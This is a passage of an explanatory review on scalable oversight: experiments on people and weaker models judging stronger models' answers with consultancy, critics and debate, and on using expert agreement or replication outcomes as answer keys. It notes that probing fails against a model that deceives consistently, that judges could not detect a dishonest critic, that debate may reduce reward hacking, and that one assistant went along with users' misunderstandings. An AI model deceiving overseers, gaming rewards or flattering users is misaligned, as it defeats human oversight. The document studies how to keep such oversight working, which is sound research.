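People sometimes overrode the model, but this lowered their accuracy. Each person had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, 192 in all, and they got 72 of those right. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had got right. So they departed from the model's answer about 175 times and were right in roughly 41% of those cases. With two options, overriding the model improves accuracy only if people are right more than 50% of the time when they do it.

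Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which people had succeeded where failure was likely. In 40 of them, the person had drawn out contradictions or pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning. In another 20, the model gave the right answer this time. The other 12 involved slips, prior knowledge, one use of an outside source and conversations that produced nothing useful. The kind of probing seen in the 40 conversations caught about a fifth of the model's errors. The researchers doubt that it would catch as many from a more advanced model, because looking for contradictions fails when a model is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

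They also tried to transfer the participants' skill to GPT-3.5. They showed it one of a participant's conversations, told it to imitate that person's strategy, and tested it on 72 new questions. The best participant's conversations raised its accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, more than anyone else's did. Those conversations were unusually long, and the researchers think they helped mainly by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider its answer. Getting better answers from a model this way is a different skill from judging its answers.

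Half of the participants first read two short arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong, although their overall accuracy was not significantly different (73%, compared with 69% for the others). Kenton and colleagues had seen something similar with language models as judges, but those judges also rejected more right answers, which the people here did not. If missing a flaw in a paper is worse than raising a false alarm, showing reviewers both arguments might be useful even without a gain in overall accuracy. The researchers hadn't planned the analysis in advance, though, and the people who read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities for their final answers.

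With a better model, people would find it even harder to outscore simple deference. Suppose the same people worked with a model that is right 90% of the time, and still rejected 18% of its right answers and 37.5% of its wrong ones. They would score about 78%, 12 points worse than if they had copied it. In practice they would probably learn to trust it more, which would bring their score closer to the model's, but they would also catch fewer of its mistakes.

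### Twenty minutes of research on every question

People recruited online for an hour's work may not try very hard, and these participants had nothing to check the model's claims against. Recchia and colleagues' main experiment addressed both problems. They paid 106 British freelancers $17.50 per question to work through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The topics were the same as before, except that the Lojban questions tested translation instead of grammar. For each question, participants stated a probability, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, revised the probability, searched the web for about 20 minutes without using generative AI, and then gave a final probability. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions.

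Half of the participants also received research guidance, which consisted of six questions GPT-4 had written to help people test its answer. For one item, participants had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The translations differed in a single word, and the guidance included a suggestion to look up the exact meaning of each version. It also included less urgent points, such as whether both translations had the first few words right.

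Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%. The difference was not significant (p = 0.19), and neither group did better than it would have by copying GPT-4. Among the first 67 participants, the guidance seems to have slightly lowered accuracy (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). The researchers then changed the instructions and offered the remaining 39 people $15 for each right answer, and the difference disappeared in that group.

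Ten more people answered the questions with web searches and no AI, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the main experiment, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The average is uncertain because the group is tiny and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, web research alone reached about 73% and GPT-4 alone reached 75%, but people who had both did no better. If their mistakes were unrelated, at least one of the two would have been right on 93% of the questions. Their mistakes surely overlap, since some questions are hard for everyone, but people who were good at judging which to believe should have scored higher with both than with either alone.

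The participants' confidence suggests why they didn't. After their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research helped a little, but on average it still misled them on the questions where they needed help.

Recchia and colleagues collected participants' explanations, which show how this happened. One person found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Another couldn't follow the legal material well enough to decide, and sided with the AI because they thought it was usually correct. A third worked through the suggested research questions and took findings that agreed with the AI as confirmation. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias. People seem to have become more confident whenever they found support for *any*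 of the AI's claims. But one false statement or omission can make an answer wrong even if everything else in it is true. An assistant could help a reviewer verify dozens of statements in a research paper without checking the one that matters.

The guidance may also have been too weak to help. Subject experts reviewed GPT-4's suggestions for the 12 questions it got wrong, and judged that only 39% would point a non-expert towards the right answer, rising to 55% among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A newer model might write better guidance. Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple methods they tried, which did not include debate over several rounds, and say that expert judges might show less bias. But they knew of no published experiment in which people judging a frontier model did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy, where the model argues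 for the answer it prefers.

### People and AI in other kinds of work

Recchia and colleagues' results fit a broader pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise the findings, people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. The loss was not detectable in studies from 2022 and 2023, so it may have been fading. The combination tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content. It beat both people and AI working alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but usually fell short of the AI when the AI was better.

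These results count particularly against sandwiching, which pairs a non-expert with a model better than they are and asks the non-expert for a decision. Both features were associated with losses. Specialists who still review papers better than the AI are in the favourable position, which suggests that laboratories may gain more by giving AI assistance to their existing experts than by replacing them with it. However, these results are averages over very different kinds of work, and a well-designed protocol could be an exception.

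### When a critic helped

A judge who has seen only the model's own case for its answer has little reason to reject it, but a critic can provide one. Elasky and colleagues tested this with language models in every role. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a problem and defended its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which used the same proposer but no critic. The judge could always see the whole problem, so the critic couldn't help by revealing hidden text, as debaters did in the reading experiments.

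The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test where the solver must work out the rule that transforms one grid into another. A computer can check the answers to all of them.

Plain accuracy would have overstated how well deferring judges performed. On the puzzles, a judge that accepted every solution from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would be right about 61% of the time. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1, which is the average of one F1 score for "incorrect" verdicts and one for "correct" verdicts. The F1 score for "incorrect" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of incorrect solutions the judge finds, and the score for "correct" verdicts works the same way. A judge that accepts everything finds no incorrect solutions, so its macro-F1 is only 0.38 out of 1.

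The critic helped in three of the five pairs of models. The researchers also reviewed transcripts to see how often the judge worked through the problem itself instead of summarising the other models' output.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 from the critic, in points | Judge checks for itself, no critic | Judge checks for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 98–100% | 100% |
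| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4, not significant | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant | 61–67% | 25–53% |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic has to offer a "usable advantage", which requires the critic to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge largely stopped checking once it had a critic.

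The strong model was better at checking solutions than at producing them in all five pairs, but in two pairs the critic didn't help. Neither this advantage nor being a much better programmer than the judge was enough to ensure that the critic helped.

Where the critic did help, the main effect was that the judge endorsed wrong solutions less often. That rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected right solutions about as often as before. The critic could point to something specific, such as an input on which the program fails or a grid that breaks the proposed rule. Further rounds of rebuttal added nothing to the gain from a single opening criticism.

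*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that further rounds can help a weaker judge. The researchers handicapped a judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. Its verdicts held up better with a critic than without one, and better still when the first model could reply. With the ordinary judge, the reply made no difference. This seems to conflict with the results in the table, where the weakest judges gained nothing from a critic. One possible explanation is that a capable model can still follow a good criticism when its reasoning and word count are restricted, while a model like Qwen3-4B can't.

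### Checking the critic, or deferring to it

The high rates of checking in the table cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct. In a June update to *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which added mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) compared the judge's recall (the proportion of cases that it labels correctly) when the critic was right and when it was wrong. For the stronger Qwen pair, one of those that a critic helped, recall was 88% when the critic was right and 47% when it was wrong. The two weaker pairs showed smaller drops, of 25 and 34 points.

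Some of this is expected, since the problems a critic gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too. But Elasky and colleagues think much of the gain comes from the critic's superior ability, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping" it, even though the prompt told the judge to work out the solution independently. This fits poorly with their earlier emphasis on judges that verify. A judge can work through the problem and still defer to the critic.

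A commenter on the update also objected that macro-F1 favours judges who say "correct" and "incorrect" about equally often, so a critic could raise the score just by making the judge less agreeable. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures. The critic improved accuracy by about 11 points on the puzzles and by 7.6 points for the stronger Qwen pair on programming, so the gains are not just an effect of the metric, though they are somewhat smaller than under macro-F1. On mathematics, accuracy rose by 2.5 points for that pair and 5.0 for gpt-oss.

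Even the mathematics figure for gpt-oss needs careful interpretation, because it compares the critic with a proposer that argues for its own solution. The judge's macro-F1 was 0.750 when it saw only the solution, without any arguments, and 0.746 when it saw the full debate. So the critic only undid the harm from the proposer's advocacy. Consultancy similarly made people worse at judging claims about COVID-19 in Rahman and colleagues' experiment.

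The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree is not really an opponent, and that the setup "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", meaning an AI system for marking answers. Elasky and colleagues accept that their debate isn't adversarial. This matters for oversight because the critic in these experiments had no reason to mislead the judge, so a judge could do well by following the critic without being able to detect a dishonest one.

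### What has to be true for assistance to improve judgement

For assistance to improve judgement, the assistant has to be better than the judge at finding errors, and the judge has to be able to confirm an error more easily than they could have found it. Recchia and colleagues' participants had trouble with the second requirement. When a programming critic names an input that crashes the program, the judge can trace what happens, but a freelancer with 20 minutes and no legal training has no comparable way to test a claim about the law of evidence.

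Research contains both kinds of claim. Take the paper from earlier that reports a new way to make language models honest. If a critic objects that some of the test questions also appear in the training data, a software engineer can search for them. If the critic objects that the tests measure politeness more than honesty, the engineer can understand the objection but have no way to settle it, and will probably trust whoever seems more competent. Elasky and colleagues hope that debate can break a fuzzy judgement into smaller claims that a judge can check, such as whether an experiment has a confounding factor, but they say they have not tested this.

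It may also help to form a view before seeing the AI's. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants asked the assistant for facts and definitions first, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. Their paper cites a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which found that teams did worse when the AI gave its answer before the person had tried the problem. But forming a view first isn't enough by itself. Recchia and colleagues' participants all committed to a probability before they saw the AI's answer, and this helped them little because their first view was close to a guess. The AI can also defer to the person. The assistant in Bowman and colleagues' experiment sometimes went along with people's misunderstandings, so an assistant may seem to confirm a reviewer's mistaken hunch.

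Finally, the judge and the assistant need to make different mistakes. Elasky and colleagues always took both from the same developer, and they acknowledge that such models may share blind spots, which a critic from another developer might expose. People presumably make different mistakes from language models, which should make them useful judges, but they lose that advantage if they adopt the model's errors after reading its answer.

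An overall accuracy score doesn't show whether people deferred to the model. A study has to report separately how often the judge accepts the AI's right answers and how often the judge accepts its wrong ones. The difference between these rates is Youden's J, which Elasky and colleagues calculated in reply to a commenter. It is 0 for a judge who always defers and 1 for a perfect judge. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, people accepted about 82% of GPT-3.5's right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones, so they scored about 0.2. Before anyone relies on a critic, Elasky and colleagues recommend checking whether it spots errors better than the judge does and whether the judge will verify what it says. Calculating J or testing a critic this way requires a set of cases whose right verdicts are already known, and for research someone would first have to build that set.

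## What does expert accuracy mean when research has no answer key?

The obvious way to build such a set is to ask experts for verdicts on some papers and treat those verdicts as correct. A judge's "accuracy" then means agreement with experts, which can come from knowing what they know or from making the same mistakes. In the QuALITY experiments, by contrast, the story determined the right answer.

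Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting their references. The committees would agree with each other without being right. If a sandwiching study scored non-experts by their agreement with these committees, a non-expert who also counted references would succeed, and one who found a fatal error that both committees had missed would lose marks for it.

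Disagreement between experts is also hard to interpret. If they give opposite answers to a question with one right answer, at least one is wrong. But some questions reviewers answer have no single right answer, and on those, two reviewers who disagree may both have judged well.

### Which parts of a verdict have a fact behind them

A verdict on a paper combines several judgements. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked its 2014 reviewers to comment on a paper's quality (including whether its claims were well supported), clarity, originality and significance, and then give one overall score from 1 to 10. An answer key could settle some of these judgements more fully than others, as the earlier example of a paper about training a language model to be more honest illustrates.

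Whether research is correct is a matter of fact, even if nobody knows the answer yet. This includes whether the researchers computed their averages properly and whether another team running the same code would get the same numbers.

Whether a paper's claims are supported depends partly on facts, such as whether any test questions also appeared in the training data. It also depends on how much doubt a reader will accept, for example in treating good results on honesty tests as enough evidence of honesty in ordinary use. A later experiment could still show that this inference was wrong.

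Novelty is also partly checkable and partly a matter of judgement. Researchers can usually find out with a thorough search whether anyone has already published the method, but to decide whether it was an obvious next step, they have to judge what others in the field would have thought of.

Judging how important a paper is partly means predicting its influence. In five years it will be clear whether other laboratories use the method, but no later event can settle whether honesty deserved more research effort than some other problem.

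An overall score hides these differences. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that NeurIPS reviewers disagreed partly because they weighted quality, clarity, originality and significance differently. If so, a non-expert could get every fact about the honesty paper right and still count as inaccurate for giving originality more weight than the expert did.

### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice measured how often experts agree. In 2014, programme chairs Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Committees accepting papers at random at the conference's usual rate would have disagreed on about 36%.

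One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, but only 22, about half of each list, were on both. Many researchers had expected more overlap. With so few accepted papers, the estimate is rough, and the true overlap could be below 40% or above 60%.

The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports almost the same result. The committees disagreed on 23% of papers, compared with 35% for random decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. In some cases, one committee found an incorrect proof or a closely related earlier paper that the other missed. Those disagreements were about facts, and sharing what one committee found might have resolved them. Others were probably differences of taste. Even co-authors disagree roughly a third of the time when comparing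 their joint papers.

Slides from NeurIPS 2025 still present these experiments as the evidence on variance in peer review. The figures may be out of date, since the main track had 21,575 valid submissions that year, 13 times as many as in 2014. But the results in 2014 and 2021 were similar, which gives some reason to think that growth alone hasn't changed them much.

For a sandwiching study, scores are more useful than decisions to accept or reject, because they show how far apart two judges are. The average scores from the two committees had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and 0.59 in 2021, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. To find out why the correlation wasn't higher, Cortes and Lawrence divided each 2014 score into three parts:

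Score = reviewers' shared view of the paper + this reviewer's general leniency + this reviewer's own view of the paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After Cortes and Lawrence corrected for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share. They call the shared part "objective quality", but their calculation can identify only what reviewers have in common. If all the reviewers overrate papers with elaborate mathematics, that mistake is counted as objective quality.

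### Where the figure of 0.41 comes from

*AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in research, describes an AI reviewer whose scores correlate at 0.42 with a human reviewer's, comparable to the 0.41 between two humans. The figures come from *Tech Overview*, Jiang and Ng's web page about a free reviewing tool. They sampled 300 submissions to ICLR 2025, another leading machine-learning conference, and discarded three that had no human scores. The tool rated each paper on seven dimensions, such as originality and the soundness of its experiments. Jiang and Ng used 150 papers to work out how to combine the ratings into one score, then tested the result on the other 147.

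They conclude that the tool is approaching human-level performance, but the comparison shows only that it agrees with a reviewer about as well as a second reviewer does, and human reviewers don't agree very well. The sample is also small. If each of the 147 papers contributed one pair of reviewers, the true correlation between humans could plausibly be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.54. Kong and colleagues also point out that a reviewer can be consistent but lenient, biased or shallow.

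### The highest agreement a judge can expect

A correlation of 0.41 between experts limits how well *any* judge can agree with them. Suppose that each expert's score is the sum of a shared view of the paper and a private error. The errors are equally large on average and have nothing to do with one another. The correlation between two experts is then the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared view:

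*r* = variance of the shared view ÷ total variance = 0.41

The best possible judge would know the shared view exactly but couldn't predict an expert's private error. Its correlation with one expert would be:

√*r* = √0.41 ≈ 0.64

Averaging several experts cancels some of their private errors. With the mean of *k* experts, the best judge's correlation would be:

√(*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

For four experts this is √(1.64 ÷ 2.23), or about 0.86. A fifth expert, who also makes private errors, would correlate with the same mean at only about 0.55. These values are approximate because Jiang and Ng's figure is a rank correlation and the formulas are for ordinary correlations.

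A judge could exceed these ceilings only by sharing the experts' individual errors. For instance, an assistant that had read everything one expert wrote might predict that expert's dislikes, which would raise agreement without improving the judgement.

The NeurIPS data suggest that 0.86 is optimistic. In Cortes and Lawrence's model, the scores of two single reviewers have a correlation of 0.50 after the correction for leniency. If reviewers' errors were independent, the average scores of two committees of three should have a correlation of 0.75, but the observed correlation was 0.55. Cortes and Lawrence regard 0.55 as consistent with 0.50, but 0.50 is the prediction for two individuals, and 0.55 was measured between committees. Perhaps reviewers on the same committee moved their scores closer together during discussion, which would make their errors look like a shared view. Reviewers at ICLR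 also discuss papers, so 0.41 may overstate their independent agreement.

The correlation between the committees gives a more direct estimate. If two committee averages correlate at 0.55, the best possible judge would have a correlation of √0.55, or 0.74, with one of them. The same calculation with the 2021 figure gives 0.77.

### What this does to the share of the gap closed

Calculating the share of the gap closed requires a score for the experts, which a researcher can measure when there is an answer key. When experts *are* the key, there are several candidates, and they give very different results. Take some imaginary non-experts whose correlation with an expert is 0.20 alone and 0.35 with an assistant:

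| What counts as the experts' score | Correlation | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect agreement with the expert | 1.00 | 19% |
| The best possible judge | 0.64 | 34% |
| A second expert | 0.41 | 71% |

Only the last row compares non-experts with experts doing the same job. That comparison is probably the right choice for a sandwiching study, but its result is sensitive to the true correlation between experts. The same non-experts would have closed 44% of the gap if that correlation were 0.54, and 214% if it were 0.27.

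A share above 100% is possible even with a perfect estimate. Non-experts with a correlation of 0.50 would close 143% of the gap, because they would predict an expert's score better than another expert could. They might do this by being less erratic than a single expert or by following the field's conventions more closely, and the share alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The comparison also has to avoid measuring experts against their own scores. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) asked human reviewers and four language models to score 70 one-page research proposals by student teams. Individual reviewers had an average correlation of 0.58 with the human panel's average, compared with 0.28 to 0.46 for the models. But each reviewer's own score was part of that average. In a panel of three, reviewers whose scores were uncorrelated with each other would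 still each have a correlation of 0.58 with the panel's average. The humans' lead may therefore be smaller than it appears, and a fairer test would compare each reviewer with the average of the others.

The choice of measure also affects which judge looks more accurate. GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the panel's than individual reviewers' scores were, with an average error of 0.48 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.57, but the reviewers came closer to the panel's ranking of the proposals. Qwen 2.5 72B had an average error of 0.58 points, but its rankings of proposals on the same topic were almost unrelated to the panel's. A judge can get close to most of the panel's scores by rating every proposal slightly above average, but those ratings don't help anyone choose which work to continue.

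### Do AI judges see the same novelty as experts?

The models in Chen and colleagues' study came closest to human reviewers on detail and clarity, but most did worse on novelty and feasibility. Two other 2026 studies looked at novelty more closely.

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which scientists judged AI-generated hypotheses about the questions in their own recent preprints. The hypotheses came from 26 language models, which were given the scientific puzzle and its background but not the scientists' own hypotheses. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. They rated each hypothesis on its novelty, its feasibility, the probability that it was true and their willingness to adopt it.

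The researchers then gave three AI judges the same instructions. None had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists on any of these qualities. These correlations understate the judges' performance, because each scientist's rating contains private error. If these ratings were as noisy as the ICLR scores, even a perfect judge would reach only 0.64. But the judges also did badly on a simpler test, predicting which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated as more novel. OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the literature, was right 43% of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. The three judges were models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

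*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that newer models disagreed with experts about which research questions were novel. The researchers reconstructed the question behind each of 50 published papers on language processing and machine learning, and paired it with the best of five questions that GPT-5.5 had written from the same background papers. Two experts, who didn't know which was which, and two AI judges then chose the less obvious question in each pair.

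| Judge | Preferred the published question | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 78% | 14% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 56% | 38% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 82% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18% | 52% | 30% |

The experts agreed with each other on 60% of the pairs. Agreement between an expert and a model ranged from 22% (Expert 1 and Gemini) to 40%.

The two experts agreed on 60% of pairs, but because both usually preferred the published question, they would have agreed on about 49% even if their choices on individual pairs had been unrelated. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only about 0.21 for the two experts. With 50 pairs, that isn't clearly different from zero. Kappa is between 0.03 and 0.06 for an expert and a model, and 0.09 for the two models. So the study gives good evidence that experts and models lean in opposite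 directions, but weak evidence that the experts could agree on *which* questions were exceptions. Either expert's choices would therefore be an unreliable answer key for a sandwiching study.

### What an assistant can add when it disagrees with experts

A non-expert who deferred to Gemini on every pair would match Expert 1 only 22% of the time, while picking one of the two questions at random would match about 46% of the time. In the exam-question experiments, people could raise their scores by accepting the model's answers wherever they were unsure. Here, doing the same would lower their scores, and a more persuasive assistant would lower them further.

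The assistant might still supply useful facts. The experts complained that many of GPT-5.5's questions were narrow and too closely tied to the background papers, so Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the AI judges to rate how much each question depended on a single source, from 0 to 3 (most dependent). Gemini gave the published questions an average of 0.47 and each model's questions an average between 1.00 and 1.55. Gemini had disagreed with the experts about novelty, but these ratings were consistent with their complaint.

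An assistant could similarly search for earlier versions of the honesty paper's method, list what differs, and let the judge decide whether it matters. But the judge has to know which facts to ask for. In this study, experts pointed out that narrowness mattered, which the non-experts in a sandwiching study would have to work out for themselves.

Training can also bring a model's judgements closer to those of experts. Bao and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on their survey ratings. In biology, it correctly predicted 69% of the time which of two hypotheses a scientist would find more novel. As a rough benchmark, they found that conference reviewers agree with one another on 61% of comparisons between papers, though these involved finished papers and different people.

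This method uses thousands of expert ratings, which the sandwiching design withholds until the end. An assistant trained this way could help non-experts imitate existing experts, but the result would provide little evidence about supervising work that no expert can judge. The model would learn the experts' preferences along with their knowledge. Scientists in the survey were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, and rated them as more feasible and more likely to be true. They may have been right, since a specialist's own ideas are often sensible, but the ratings don't show whether the scientists were judging well or favouring their own work.

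### Is agreement with experts a good enough target?

Expert agreement is a good enough measure for some purposes. If a laboratory would otherwise rely on senior researchers' ratings, using assisted non-experts who reproduced those ratings would not make its verdicts worse. Errors that experts don't share are also manageable, because a study can average more experts or collect more papers. Abandoning expert agreement would require a better measure, and there may not be one for a new paper on the day it appears.

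Experts also seem more reliable about bad work than good. In 2014, both NeurIPS committees rejected 101 of the 166 papers, but each accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted. Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence compared the original scores with the number of citations each paper had received. Among the rejected papers they could trace, higher scores went with more citations, though only weakly (a correlation of 0.22). Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes any relationship harder to detect. Still, these results suggest that expert verdicts would make a better answer key for a study of screening out weak papers than for one of picking the best.

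Reviewers had particular trouble judging importance. NeurIPS also asked them whether a paper could have a major impact, and the two committees' answers correlated at only 0.27. By the same calculation as before, the best possible judge's answers would correlate at 0.52 with one committee's average. The reviewers' impact answers predicted the citations of accepted papers slightly better than their quality scores did, but the correlation was still 0.16.

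The more serious objection is that averaging does not remove mistakes that experts share. Suppose that only half of the variance in the experts' shared view reflects the truth about the papers, and the rest reflects a common misconception unrelated to it. Someone who knew the truth perfectly would have a correlation of 0.45 with one expert and 0.61 with the mean of four. Someone who held the experts' shared view, misconception included, would have correlations of 0.64 and 0.86. Adding experts makes the answer key more consistent, but the person who knows the truth still scores lower than the person who shares the misconception.

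Bowkis and colleagues expect shared mistakes of this kind on hard-to-supervise tasks. In alignment research, for example, most experts might accept the same flawed test of honesty. An assistant that helped a non-expert see the flaw would appear to have made the non-expert less accurate when scored against those experts.

One partial remedy is to let the experts see what the non-experts found. If an assisted non-expert reports an error in a proof, an expert who missed it can check the proof and, if the error is real, correct the key so that the non-expert gets credit. This works much less well when a non-expert objects that an honesty test actually measures politeness, since the experts may reject the objection for the same reason they accepted the test. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as a failed replication or a later result, could then show who was right.

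## Can non-experts judge research whose outcome is later known?

For some research, evidence from outside the panel arrives later, when another team repeats the study, someone carries out the proposal, or an experiment produces its results. Non-experts and experts can then both be scored against the outcome, without assuming that either group is right.

People without specialist training predict whether studies will replicate somewhat better than chance, and in a direct comparison beginners did about as well as more experienced assessors. Experts did no better than guessing when they predicted which of two machine-learning methods would win. There appears to be no published study in which non-experts made such predictions with an AI's help, so the evidence shows how much room there is for assistance to improve predictions, but not whether it does.

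### What a later outcome measures

A replication tests the same claim on new data. For the paper about training a language model to be more honest, another team might apply the method to a different model and run the honesty tests again. Success would make the reported effect more believable, but the result could replicate even if the tests measure politeness instead of honesty. Failure could mean that the original result was a fluke or that the method works only on some models.

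The outcome also depends on what counts as success. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) attempted to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers. By the most common standard, a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original, 55% of the claims and 49% of the papers replicated. Across the thirteen measures of success they compared, the rate ranged from 29% to 75%. Someone who predicted that every paper would replicate could therefore score anywhere in that range, depending on the measure.

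These replications were part of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA funded to find cheaper ways of assessing research. SCORE also reran the original analyses on the original data and had independent analysts try other reasonable ones. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), the programme's measures of credibility were only weakly related. So a judge who predicts replication well may be poor at predicting whether a result holds up under a different analysis.

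Carrying out a proposal shows whether the idea worked for one team, and a good idea can fail through poor execution. A published result is the weakest of these answer keys because it establishes only what the researchers reported, which may not replicate.

### Laypeople's predictions of replication

In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers asked 233 people without a PhD in psychology to predict whether 27 prominent findings would replicate. Their predictions were correct 59% of the time. When the researchers also told them how strong the original study's evidence was, accuracy rose to 67%.

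The eight-point improvement is slightly larger than the gain from debating COVID-19 claims with an AI in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Here, people received a fact about the original data, and nobody argued for either answer. An AI assistant could find the same fact in a paper's statistics and explain it in plain language. The fact would mislead people if the researchers had reported only their best run.

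The 59% figure may not hold in more technical fields. Most people have some experience of how others behave, which may help them recognise an implausible claim in social psychology, but they have no similar experience of how a language model responds to a new training method.

### Beginners and experienced assessors

A PhD in psychology may not help much either. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues compared beginners with more experienced assessors on 100 claims, 29 of which the project later tested in large replications. Participants gave an estimate, discussed the claim with others and then revised their estimate, which is the method used by repliCATS, one of the two teams that collected human forecasts for SCORE.

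After discussion, the experienced participants averaged 0.57 accuracy (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.61), and the beginners' accuracy was not significantly different. The two groups' judgements correlated at 0.48 across the 100 claims, so they tended to trust the same ones. Beginners changed their estimates and confidence more during discussion.

This is weaker evidence against expertise than it appears. With only 29 outcomes, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The experienced group knew more about research methods in general but didn't specialize in every topic the claims covered. Marcoci and colleagues call for more research into who the right experts are for this task.

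The larger SCORE forecasts did somewhat better. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody et al., 2026) reports forecasts for 3,000 papers and checks them against 37 replications. The forecasts came from the repliCATS discussions and from Replication Markets, where participants traded assets whose value depended on whether a study replicated. The markets classified 73% of the outcomes correctly and the discussion groups 68%. When each claim that replicated was paired with each one that failed, the claim that replicated had the higher forecast in about 76% of pairs with either method, compared with 50% for guessing.

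The Center for Open Science's summary gives higher success rates, 78% and 76%, because it uses the best measure for each method. With 37 outcomes, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so these differences are too small to interpret. Always predicting the more common outcome would probably score a little over 50%, judging by replication rates in the wider programme.

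### Could an AI help with these forecasts?

SCORE also funded three automated systems. In *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*, Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) found that the systems could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that didn't, so a non-expert would have gained nothing by deferring to them.

A public competition has since produced better systems. Each forecast is scored by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a successful replication and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better, and forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. No team beat 0.25 in the first round, which had 132 claims, but every team's best model did in the second, which had 130. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63% between rounds.

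In the third round, which moved to health research and had just 41 claims, only 8 of 15 teams beat 0.25. The forecasts still carried some information. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, 61% of the claims in the top fifth of forecasts replicated, compared with 29% in the bottom fifth. The models were too confident about the claims they rated highest, which could mislead a non-expert who took their probabilities at face value.

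The closest test of people and AI together used researchers as participants. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) ran prediction markets in 2023 on whether 30 social-science claims would replicate. The 97 participants were PhD students, academics and other people with doctorates. They traded alongside simple software agents, which had learned from 402 earlier replications and used features such as a paper's statistics and where it was published. The forecast was the final price of a "will replicate" asset.

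The agents trading alone predicted that all 30 claims would replicate, so they were right on the 17 that did. Markets with both people and agents were right on 16. The researchers also ran markets with only people for 15 of the claims. By closing price, those markets were right on 9 of the 15, compared with 7 for the mixed markets and 8 for the agents.

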